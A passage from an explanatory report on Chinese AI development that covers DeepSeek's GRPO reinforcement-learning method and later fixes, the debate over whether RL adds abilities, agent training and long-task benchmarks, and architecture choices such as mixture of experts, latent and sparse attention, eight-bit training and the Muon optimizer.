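4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the tokens in the others become less likely.

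If two of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in a mistaken step that the model later corrected.

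The full quantity that training tries to maximise, in the DeepSeekMath version, is:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

The sums run over the answers *i* in the group and the tokens *t* in each answer. *G* is the number of answers, *L* is the length of an answer in tokens and *A* is its advantage. The ratio *r* is a token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The "clip" term limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. If ε is 0.2, for instance, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further.

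The last term, *D*, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek gave the R1 models much more freedom to change than its earlier mathematics model. It lowered β from 0.04 to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. In R1's first RL stage it also set ε to 10, so the limit on tokens in a right answer applied only after a token had become 11 times as likely. Guo and colleagues found that a lower limit discarded the training signal from many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable.

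In the original test, GRPO raised the small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. GPT-4 scored 52.9% at the time. Most of the final score came from the data, since DeepSeek had already trained the model on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text.

GRPO's main benefit is that it needs less memory and fewer tuning runs than the older method, PPO, which helps developers who are short of chips. Guo and colleagues compared the two on a small model and found PPO considerably worse at a common default setting, but close to GRPO after they tuned a single parameter. A developer with plenty of chips and time could therefore have got similar results with PPO.

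### How original was R1?

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. It said it had used large-scale RL to train the model to reason step by step, but it didn't publish the algorithm, the rewards or the data. DeepSeek therefore knew that the approach worked, but had to develop its own method.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this kind of head start to the first four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched. It notes that several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including its base model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its estimate for o1 is ten times higher, though it calls that number speculative.

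GRPO was DeepSeek's own work and predates the o1 preview by seven months. The R1-Zero result was new to the public, although OpenAI may have known it already. In overall ability, R1 quickly caught up with OpenAI's o1 models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives R1 139.3 on its general index, against 135.2 for the o1 preview and 142.3 for the full o1. The margins of error for R1 and the full o1 overlap.

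### Who adopted GRPO, and who corrected it

GRPO became a common starting point for open research on reasoning, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes to its efficiency and R1's success. American companies also used it. Meta's SWE-RL project used it to train a model to repair software, comparing the model's fixes with those programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

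Other researchers soon found faults in the method, and many of the best-known fixes also came from China. DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, dealt with groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The rewards in such a group are equal, so no answer has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. DAPO discards these groups and trains only on questions that the model sometimes but not always gets right.

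DAPO also changed how answers of different lengths count. The original formula divides by the length of each answer, which makes it lenient towards long, wrong answers. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000 tokens. DAPO gives every token in the group equal weight. It also sets the upper and lower clipping limits separately, so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability.

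Alibaba's Qwen team had trouble training mixture-of-experts models, because a small update can send a token through different parts of the network and sharply change its probability. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) addressed this with GSPO, which compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. MiniMax noticed that clipping tended to discard the signal from rare but important words such as "wait". Its CISPO method limits the weight of such tokens but still learns from them.

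The most telling test came from Meta's *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025), which used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare RL methods and found that some level off at a higher score than others, however much compute they get. The recipe it recommends includes MiniMax's CISPO. This is better evidence of CISPO's value than MiniMax's own results, because an American company with plenty of chips chose it after comparing the alternatives. However, the recipe comes from published research, and nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google knows which algorithms their best models use.

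None of this gives China a lasting advantage, because the methods are public. The returns to new algorithms may also be shrinking, as DeepSeek's experience with V4.1-Flash suggests.

### Does RL add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. The answer affects how much these methods can help a developer with a weaker base model.

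Shao and colleagues raised the question in the paper that introduced GRPO. They measured their model with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right, and maj@k, which counts it as solved if the most common answer among *k* attempts is right. RL improved maj@k but not pass@k. They concluded that the model could already produce the right answers, and that RL made them come up more often without improving the model's fundamental abilities. They suspected that their setup was partly responsible, because they had used only familiar questions and a simple way of sampling answers.

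In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua tested the idea on a wider range of models and on tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods don't take a model beyond what its base can already do, and may even narrow its range. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, did extend what a model could solve.

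A simple example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. After RL, it solves the first problem 90% of the time but never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average solved | After RL, average solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Critics answered that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have about a 63% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and on that measure the models trained with RL kept their lead when given many attempts. The objection about guessing is weaker for programming, where random code almost never passes a good set of tests.

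Another reply was that the RL runs had been too short. In a project called ProRL, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the base model failed on every attempt. The two results are compatible if short runs mostly sharpen existing abilities and long ones can add new ones. Developers now use far more RL than either group did, so these 2025 experiments on small models can't settle whether RL adds new abilities to frontier systems.

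In practice, reliability may matter as much as new ability. A user who asks for one answer doesn't benefit from a model that gets it right on the eightieth try, unless something can pick out the correct answer. Reliability matters even more for agents, and RL that only improved reliability could still turn a useless agent into a useful one. If a job takes 100 steps and every step has to succeed, a model that is 95% reliable at each step finishes less than 1% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable finishes 37% of the time.

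The dispute matters for China's position because it concerns how far RL can make up for weak pretraining. If the Tsinghua group is broadly right, it can't, and developers are limited by their access to large pretraining runs. If the Nvidia result holds at scale, long RL runs can raise that limit, but they also take a lot of chips.

### Training agents

R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. Guo and colleagues expected to fix this in the next version, since they thought a suitable RL environment wouldn't be hard to build. Over the following year, Chinese developers put much of their effort into agents.

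Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a reasoning version, K2 Thinking, that November. Moonshot says K2 Thinking can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row and stay on task (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). Its announcement mentioned only post-training, and Artificial Analysis (2025) took the release as further evidence that RL was driving progress on long tasks with tools. On Epoch AI's index, the K2 family rose from 140.4 to 145.1 in four months, apparently without a new round of pretraining. That was still below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April.

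Training agents takes much more preparation than training R1 on mathematics problems did, because each software task needs its own environment and tests. One check may take minutes, leaving expensive chips idle. DeepSeek had this problem with R1, whose training data included about 8,000 real bugs. It ran the slow checks alongside other work to keep the chips in use, but large-scale RL on software was still impractical. By V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek was running millions of isolated environments at once.

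Epoch AI argues that developers with little compute will probably still have to build their own environments and do the RL themselves, even if they copy a stronger model's outputs, because a model has to learn from its own mistakes to reason well across many settings.

Training agents also takes a lot of compute. If an agent makes 300 tool calls and writes 1,000 tokens around each, a single attempt takes 300,000 tokens, and a GRPO group of 16 attempts takes 4.8 million. For most of its run, R1-Zero used at most about 524,000 tokens per group. Fast text generation is therefore even more valuable for training agents than it was for R1.

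Moonshot responded by storing most of K2 Thinking's parameters in four bits each. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that such low precision usually harms long reasoning, so the company simulated it during post-training to let the model adapt. Four-bit storage roughly doubled generation speed. It also shrank the model's file to 594 gigabytes, from about a terabyte for the earlier K2, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*.

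The same article repeats a CNBC report that K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train. As with R1, this figure is unlikely to include the research behind the model. Serving speed was also a problem. Artificial Analysis measured about 8 tokens per second on Moonshot's standard service and 50 on a more expensive one, so a job of 100,000 tokens would take about three and a half hours on the first and 33 minutes on the second.

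Z.ai went in the same direction with GLM-5, from early 2026, which Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* describes as a model for agents that plan, write and debug real software. In Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, a talk on the GLM models, the speaker rated its successor, GLM-5.1, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in coding. The speaker also recommended running GLM-5.1 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for connecting a model to files and tools, and said that nearly all Chinese laboratories do this so that they can concentrate on the model. A good result from this combination is partly due to American software, though that software is far easier to replace than a model.

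### How Chinese models compare on long tasks

The best-known measure of how well AI models handle long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In mid-2025 METR published results for several DeepSeek and Qwen models.

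| Model | Released | 50% time horizon, minutes (range) | 80% time horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 39 (18–82) | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | 5.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 92 (46–169) | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | 3.8 |

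METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year. R1 scored twice as high as V3 on the AIME, but its time horizon was only nine minutes longer. At 80% reliability, the updated V3 did slightly better than either version of R1, but the margins of error are too wide to rank them. RL on short, checkable problems had evidently done little to improve performance on long, practical ones. METR spent only about a day adapting its tools to each model, so it may have underrated them a little.

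Later figures are scarce. The update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and no other Chinese model up to May 2026. In January, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, so the older DeepSeek results can't be compared directly with newer American ones.

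louismegatron, a forum writer who noticed the lack of Chinese models in the new data, argued from the old data that a Chinese model could match its American rival simply by trying twice, and still cost less. If a model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, two tries give it a 75% chance. But attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. For a model like that, a second try helps only with the last group and raises its success rate to about 58%. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked.

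*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, even a short lag makes a large difference to the work a model can do. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was five months behind in general ability, and a model that far behind on long tasks would have a horizon of about ten hours. This figure is only illustrative, because the lag on long tasks may be longer or shorter than the lag in general ability.

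Other evidence suggests that Chinese agents have improved a great deal since R1. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, though it fits the model's weakness with tools.

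Results also vary widely between Chinese developers. In one ranking of workplace agents on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, close to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (22%) and ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (16.9%). Kimi K3 scored 13.4% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 6.9%. Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor Sonnet 5 is its maker's strongest model, so GLM-5.3's result doesn't put it at the frontier.

The newest comparison also depends on the test. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that on one index, K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model. On Artificial Analysis' index, it still trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points.

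## Language modelling: DeepSeek's designs from V2 to V4

R1's reasoning depended on V3, a base model that DeepSeek had pretrained unusually cheaply. DeepSeek has described the designs that made this possible in detail, so an assessor can check how they work and how much they help. A few years earlier, Chinese language models had drawn attention mainly for their size.

### Wu Dao 2.0 and the trouble with counting parameters

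In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, a text and image model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) presented it as a sign of China's ambition to lead the world in AI, and noted that it had more parameters than Google's Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion. It was ten times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*.

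The comparison with GPT-3 was misleading. GPT-3 uses all its 175 billion parameters for every token, whereas the academy had built Wu Dao 2.0 with FastMoE, its own software for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network at a time. Having ten times as many parameters therefore did not mean that Wu Dao 2.0 did ten times as much arithmetic, let alone that it was ten times as capable. In its introduction to an interview with two of the developers, Zeta Alpha (2021) wrote that the number of parameters "is not a success by itself". DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has fewer than half as many parameters as Wu Dao 2.0 and is far more capable.

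The project was still useful. FastMoE was open source, and one of the two developers, Tang Jie, went on to lead Z.ai, whose GLM models are also mixtures of experts.

### Mixture of experts

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets a token draw on the earlier text, and then a feed-forward network processes each token on its own. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how V3 does this in 58 of its 61 layers:

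1. The layer compares the token with a learned profile of each of 256 experts and gives every expert a score.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It runs the token through those eight, and through one shared expert that handles every token.
4. It adds up the results, giving more weight to the chosen experts that scored higher.

V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5%. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. A model of the same total size that used every parameter would have needed 18 times as many. It would probably have performed better, so the saving at equal performance is probably less than 18-fold.

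The method fails if the layer keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold them become overloaded while the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to the score used to select each expert. It lowers the adjustment after any training step in which the expert was overused and raises it when the expert was underused. The adjustment affects which experts the layer picks but not how much weight their results get.

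Mixture of experts predates DeepSeek's models, as the Switch Transformer shows. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and added the shared expert and the handicap. It had already tried the first two changes in V2, its model of May 2024. At least one Western developer, the French company Mistral AI, has followed the design. Its *Mistral Large 3* (2025) describes a model with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* describes that model's layout as being in the style of V3, but with fewer and larger experts.

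The design lowers the cost of each token for anyone, but it doesn't suit a developer with only a handful of chips, because the unused experts still take up memory. DeepSeek generated text with V3 on groups of at least 320 chips. The saving is greatest for a company with enough users to keep that many busy.

### Latent attention

To write a new token, the model compares it with all the tokens before it. Each of V3's 128 attention "heads" does this separately. For each earlier token, a head uses a key, which shows how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to take from it. These keys and values are the intermediate results that fill a chip's memory on long texts.

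A key is 128 numbers long and so is a value, so a full store would need 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in V2 to reduce this:

$$c_t = W_D\,h_t,\qquad k_t = W_K\,c_t,\qquad v_t = W_V\,c_t$$

Here *h* is the layer's description of the token, a list of 7,168 numbers. A learned matrix, *W_D*, compresses it into the 512 numbers of *c*, which the model stores instead of the keys *k* and values *v*. Two other learned matrices rebuild the keys and values for all 128 heads when the model needs them. V3 also stores 64 numbers that carry the token's position, which brings the total to 576, about 57 times fewer than 32,768.

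However, few developers would have stored the full 32,768 numbers. In grouped-query attention, a common design from Google, several heads share the same keys and values. With eight groups, it stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, only 3.6 times as many as MLA. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts MLA's saving at up to 93.3%, or about 15-fold. The saving depends on which design MLA replaces, so anyone quoting a figure needs to name that design.

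DeepSeek invented MLA and found it about as accurate as full attention. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the 576-number version of MLA fell short of grouped-query attention until Z.ai changed how its training software updated the attention matrices. Z.ai kept MLA despite this trouble, which is good evidence that MLA is useful. Z.ai's difficulties also show that a published method may take work to copy.

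### Eight-bit training and slow connections

Developers usually do most of the arithmetic in training with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers, known as FP8, double the theoretical speed of the main calculations and take half the memory, but they cover a narrow range. The largest number in V3's format is 448, and the smallest above zero is about 0.002.

Training software therefore rescales each set of numbers to fit. If a set contains one extreme value of 4,480, the software divides everything by ten, so a value of 0.005 becomes 0.0005, which rounds to zero. DeepSeek scaled small groups of numbers separately, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. It used groups of 128 numbers for intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for parameters.

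DeepSeek also had to work around a weakness in its Nvidia H800 chips, which kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding the products of eight-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip every 128 terms. It also kept sensitive steps, such as attention and the choice of experts, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

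Other researchers had already trained smaller models in eight bits, but DeepSeek says V3 was the first demonstration at very large scale. By then, Nvidia had announced that its next generation of chips would have built-in support for scaling small groups of numbers. Those chips do in hardware part of what DeepSeek had programmed by hand.

The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. Slow connections are a serious handicap for a mixture of experts, which constantly sends tokens between chips. Without special measures, V3 would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that does both at once, limited each token to experts on at most four machines, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Of V3's techniques, these are the most closely tied to restricted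 hardware, and a developer with faster connections would gain less from them.

### What V3's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported V3's cost in chip-hours and converted them to dollars at $2 an hour, the rate it later used for R1.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
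| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total of 2,664,000 chip-hours is plausible. To do 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip would have to average about 340 trillion operations per second, around a third of the H800's rated 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. With 2,048 chips, pretraining took a little under two months.

DeepSeek states that the total leaves out its earlier research and its trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. That work could easily have cost more than the final run. Epoch AI found that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training. The 5,000 hours of post-training also look too few to include training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000 hours.

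Pretraining now also accounts for a smaller share of a model's total cost. Post-training V3 cost 0.2% as much as pretraining it, but for V3.2, a year later, RL alone cost more than 10% as much as pretraining.

### Sparse attention in V3.2

MLA makes each stored entry smaller, but the model still has to compare every new token with all the earlier ones. If a text doubles in length, the total number of comparisons roughly quadruples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a way to skip most of them, called DeepSeek Sparse Attention:

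1. A small "indexer", which has few heads and can work in eight bits, scores every earlier token for relevance.
2. The model selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. It applies full attention to those tokens only.

At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest V3.2 accepts, full attention covers one token in 64. The indexer still processes all of them, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, but it needs far less computation per token than full attention does.

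DeepSeek added the method to a model it already had. It first trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which tokens full attention weighted most, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion with selection on. The new model did about as well as the original in DeepSeek's tests and scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. This comparison is fairer than most because only the attention design changed, though the extra training may have hidden a small loss in quality.

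The general idea dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI researchers described a sparse transformer. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites more than a dozen other approaches. DeepSeek had itself published a forerunner, *Native Sparse Attention*, with Peking University in February 2025. DeepSeek's achievement was to make the idea work in a large, widely used model with no obvious loss of quality. Z.ai adapted this technique for GLM-5.2.

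DeepSeek trained Speciale, a variant of V3.2, to reason at greater length. It almost matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in programming contests, with a rating of 2701 against 2708, but it used an average of 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. Using 3.5 times as many tokens cancels much of the saving from making each one cheaper. DeepSeek also acknowledged that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models, attributed this to its smaller training compute, and planned to fix it with more pretraining.

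### Compressed attention in V4

DeepSeek followed this plan with V4, released in April 2026 in two sizes. The table's last column uses the six-operations rule, so it leaves out attention and all later training.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Pretraining tokens | Approximate pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
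| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Flash is perhaps the best evidence that DeepSeek's efficiency has improved. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, its base model beat V3.2's on most of the company's tests, with about a third of the active parameters and less pretraining compute than even the original V3. Design doesn't explain all of the improvement, since V4-Flash also trained on twice as much data, which DeepSeek had filtered more carefully.

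V4 saves memory by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens, and most of its layers alternate between two ways of doing so. Compressed Sparse Attention merges every four tokens into one entry and then selects the most relevant entries, as V3.2 did with single tokens. Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads them all. In a million-token text, V4-Pro selects 1,024 of 250,000 entries with the first method and reads about 7,800 with the second. Both methods also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words tend to matter most.

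The next table compares the memory four designs would need for a million-token text in a model with 61 layers, like V3 and V4-Pro.

| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Memory for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full keys and values, 128 heads | 32,768 | 4,000 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 2,048 | 250 GB |
| MLA, as in V3 | 576 | 70 GB |
| Compressed attention, as in V4-Pro | about 65 | about 5 GB |

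The first three rows assume two bytes per number, while V4 stores most numbers in one byte. The last row uses DeepSeek's claim that V4 needs about 2% of the memory of grouped-query attention. V4-Pro's published dimensions support this claim, since they give about 4.5 GB, plus a little for the indexer.

DeepSeek claims that V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its memory when the text is a million tokens long, about eight times the maximum V3.2 could accept. These savings help agents and people working with long documents. On a short question, V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2, because it has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion.

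V4's larger run was also less stable than V3's. During V3's pretraining, DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. With V4, the prediction error kept jumping, and going back helped only for a while. DeepSeek found that it could reduce the problem by choosing experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters and by capping extreme values inside the experts, though it says it doesn't fully understand why these remedies work. Competitors that read the paper can avoid some of these failures, so publication spares them some experiments as well as giving them ideas.

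By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the best closed models.

### Moonshot and the Muon optimizer

V4 also relies on another Chinese company's work on optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. For nearly a decade almost everyone used AdamW, which adjusts the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States published in 2024, calculates the changes for a whole matrix of parameters together.

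An update to a matrix pushes it in many directions at once, some strongly and some weakly. Mathematically, the update *M* can be written as *UΣVᵀ*, where *Σ* lists the strengths. Muon replaces it with roughly *UVᵀ*, which has the same directions at equal strength, so a few dominant directions can't drown out the rest. Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would be slow. Muon instead repeats a simple formula that pulls every strength *s* towards 1:

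$$s \;\rightarrow\; a\,s + b\,s^3 + c\,s^5$$

V4 starts with *a* = 3.4445, *b* = −4.7750 and *c* = 2.0315. With these values, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. The strength then keeps moving between roughly 0.7 and 1.2, so after eight steps DeepSeek switches to gentler values for the last two.

Moonshot made Muon work for large language models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, which gradually shrinks parameters to stop them growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates. It then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens and released it. For Kimi K2, it also limited attention scores to prevent sudden jumps in the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's V4 among the models trained with Muon. All of these are Chinese, though American developers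 rarely say which optimizer they use.

Moonshot reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. Two other tests support a substantial gain, at least for small models. *Muon* (2025) found that the optimizer reached the same error with 48–52% of the computation AdamW needed, in models that also used latent attention and a mixture of experts. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) tested models of up to four billion parameters and found that Muon kept its advantage with very large batches of data, which developers use to spread a training run over many chips. Muon also needs half as much memory as AdamW for the values it stores between training steps, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026).

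Some researchers doubted that Muon would scale. *Dion* (2025) estimated that with the software Moonshot had released, Muon's extra calculations would add 278 days to a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B. This was not a fundamental obstacle, since DeepSeek used Muon to train V4-Pro, which has four times as many parameters in total. DeepSeek wrote software to share out the work, and a mixture of experts helps because it consists of many small matrices instead of a few enormous ones.

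Claims about optimizers still deserve caution, because researchers often tune a new method more carefully than the old one. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, examined a variant of Muon that seemed to save a third of the training compute. With both versions properly tuned, the saving fell to about 3%, though the models were tiny and the remaining advantage grew with model size. Xin compared two kinds of Muon, so the result doesn't contradict the twofold gain over AdamW, but it is a reason to treat that figure as an upper estimate for a model as large as V4.

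If the full gain did hold, V4-Pro's pretraining would be worth about 2 × 10^25 operations with AdamW.

### Did scarcity produce these methods?

DeepSeek's designs closely fit its shortage of computing resources. MLA and compressed attention save memory, eight-bit training gets more arithmetic out of each chip, and DualPipe makes up for slow connections between chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that technical commentators credited R1's low cost partly to ingenuity under American export controls. Epoch AI argues that a developer with little computing power has good reason to gamble on a design that might save a lot of it, whereas one with enormous training runs may prefer proven methods because a failed run costs so much more.

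However, the largest laboratories want lower costs too, and with far more users they have more to gain from each byte saved. They can also test more ideas. Epoch AI found that AI laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer and reasoning models came from companies with plenty of chips.

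Nobody outside those companies can say whether their unpublished methods are better than DeepSeek's, but some hints suggest that at least a few are comparable or better. Google offered a million-token window with Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, two years before V4, without fully explaining how it made this practical. It may have had an efficient design or simply used more hardware. DeepSeek credits a 2025 OpenAI publication for the cap on extreme values that steadied V4's training. OpenAI must have developed that technique before publishing it, and may well have others it hasn't published.

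The shortage of chips probably explains what DeepSeek chose to work on better than it explains the quality of the work. Universities and small companies have far fewer chips, yet none of them invented MLA. DeepSeek had talented researchers and about two thousand chips for a single run, which was few enough to make efficiency urgent but enough to test ideas at a realistic size.

Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, and quotes Tang Jie, the Wu Dao developer, as saying that the gap with the United States may be widening. But without these methods, a company with DeepSeek's chips would have struggled to train a model like V4-Pro or to offer the public a million-token context.

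Efficient design doesn't guarantee a cheap model either. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Kimi K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts this pricing with that of R1, which DeepSeek had priced as a cheaper alternative to American models. Profit margin may explain part of the difference, but serving a model as large as K3 takes a lot of hardware however well it is designed.

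## Computer vision: face recognition, image understanding and video

Computer vision already accounted for a large share of China's leading AI papers in the 2010s, when the country's best-known successes in the field were face-recognition products. Those products contributed little to later general models. In the same decade, a Beijing laboratory found a better way to train image-recognition networks, and nearly every language model now uses that method.

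### Residual networks

Researchers at a Microsoft laboratory knew that networks with more layers tended to recognise images better, but only up to a point. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared two ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 18-layer network mislabelled 27.94% of the test pictures and the 34-layer network mislabelled 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on the training pictures, so memorising them did not explain its higher test error.

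This was odd, because a deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and use its extra layers to pass the input along unchanged. Training failed to find that solution. He and colleagues therefore made passing the input along the default:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

Here *x* is the input to a block of layers, *F(x)* is what the block calculates and *y* is the output. An ordinary block has to produce *y* from scratch, whereas a residual block learns only the difference between *y* and *x*. If the best output is *x* unchanged, the block can push *F* towards zero. Adding *x* requires no extra parameters. It cut the 34-layer network's error rate to 25.03% but hardly affected the 18-layer network's (27.88%). The team then built networks of up to 152 layers and won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a system whose top five guesses missed the right label for only 3.57% of the pictures.

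In *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*, Bela gives the usual explanation of the original problem, that the learning signal weakens as it passes through many layers. Kaiming He and his colleagues thought this unlikely in their own networks, where they had measured healthy signals, and left the question open.

Transformers use the same formula. As *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains, each attention step and each feed-forward network adds its result to a running description of the token. DeepSeek's V3 has 61 layers with two such steps in each, so it makes 122 additions. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the running total keeps growing, so later steps have less effect on it. If 100 updates are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their total is ten times the size of any single update, and the next one changes it by only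 about a tenth.

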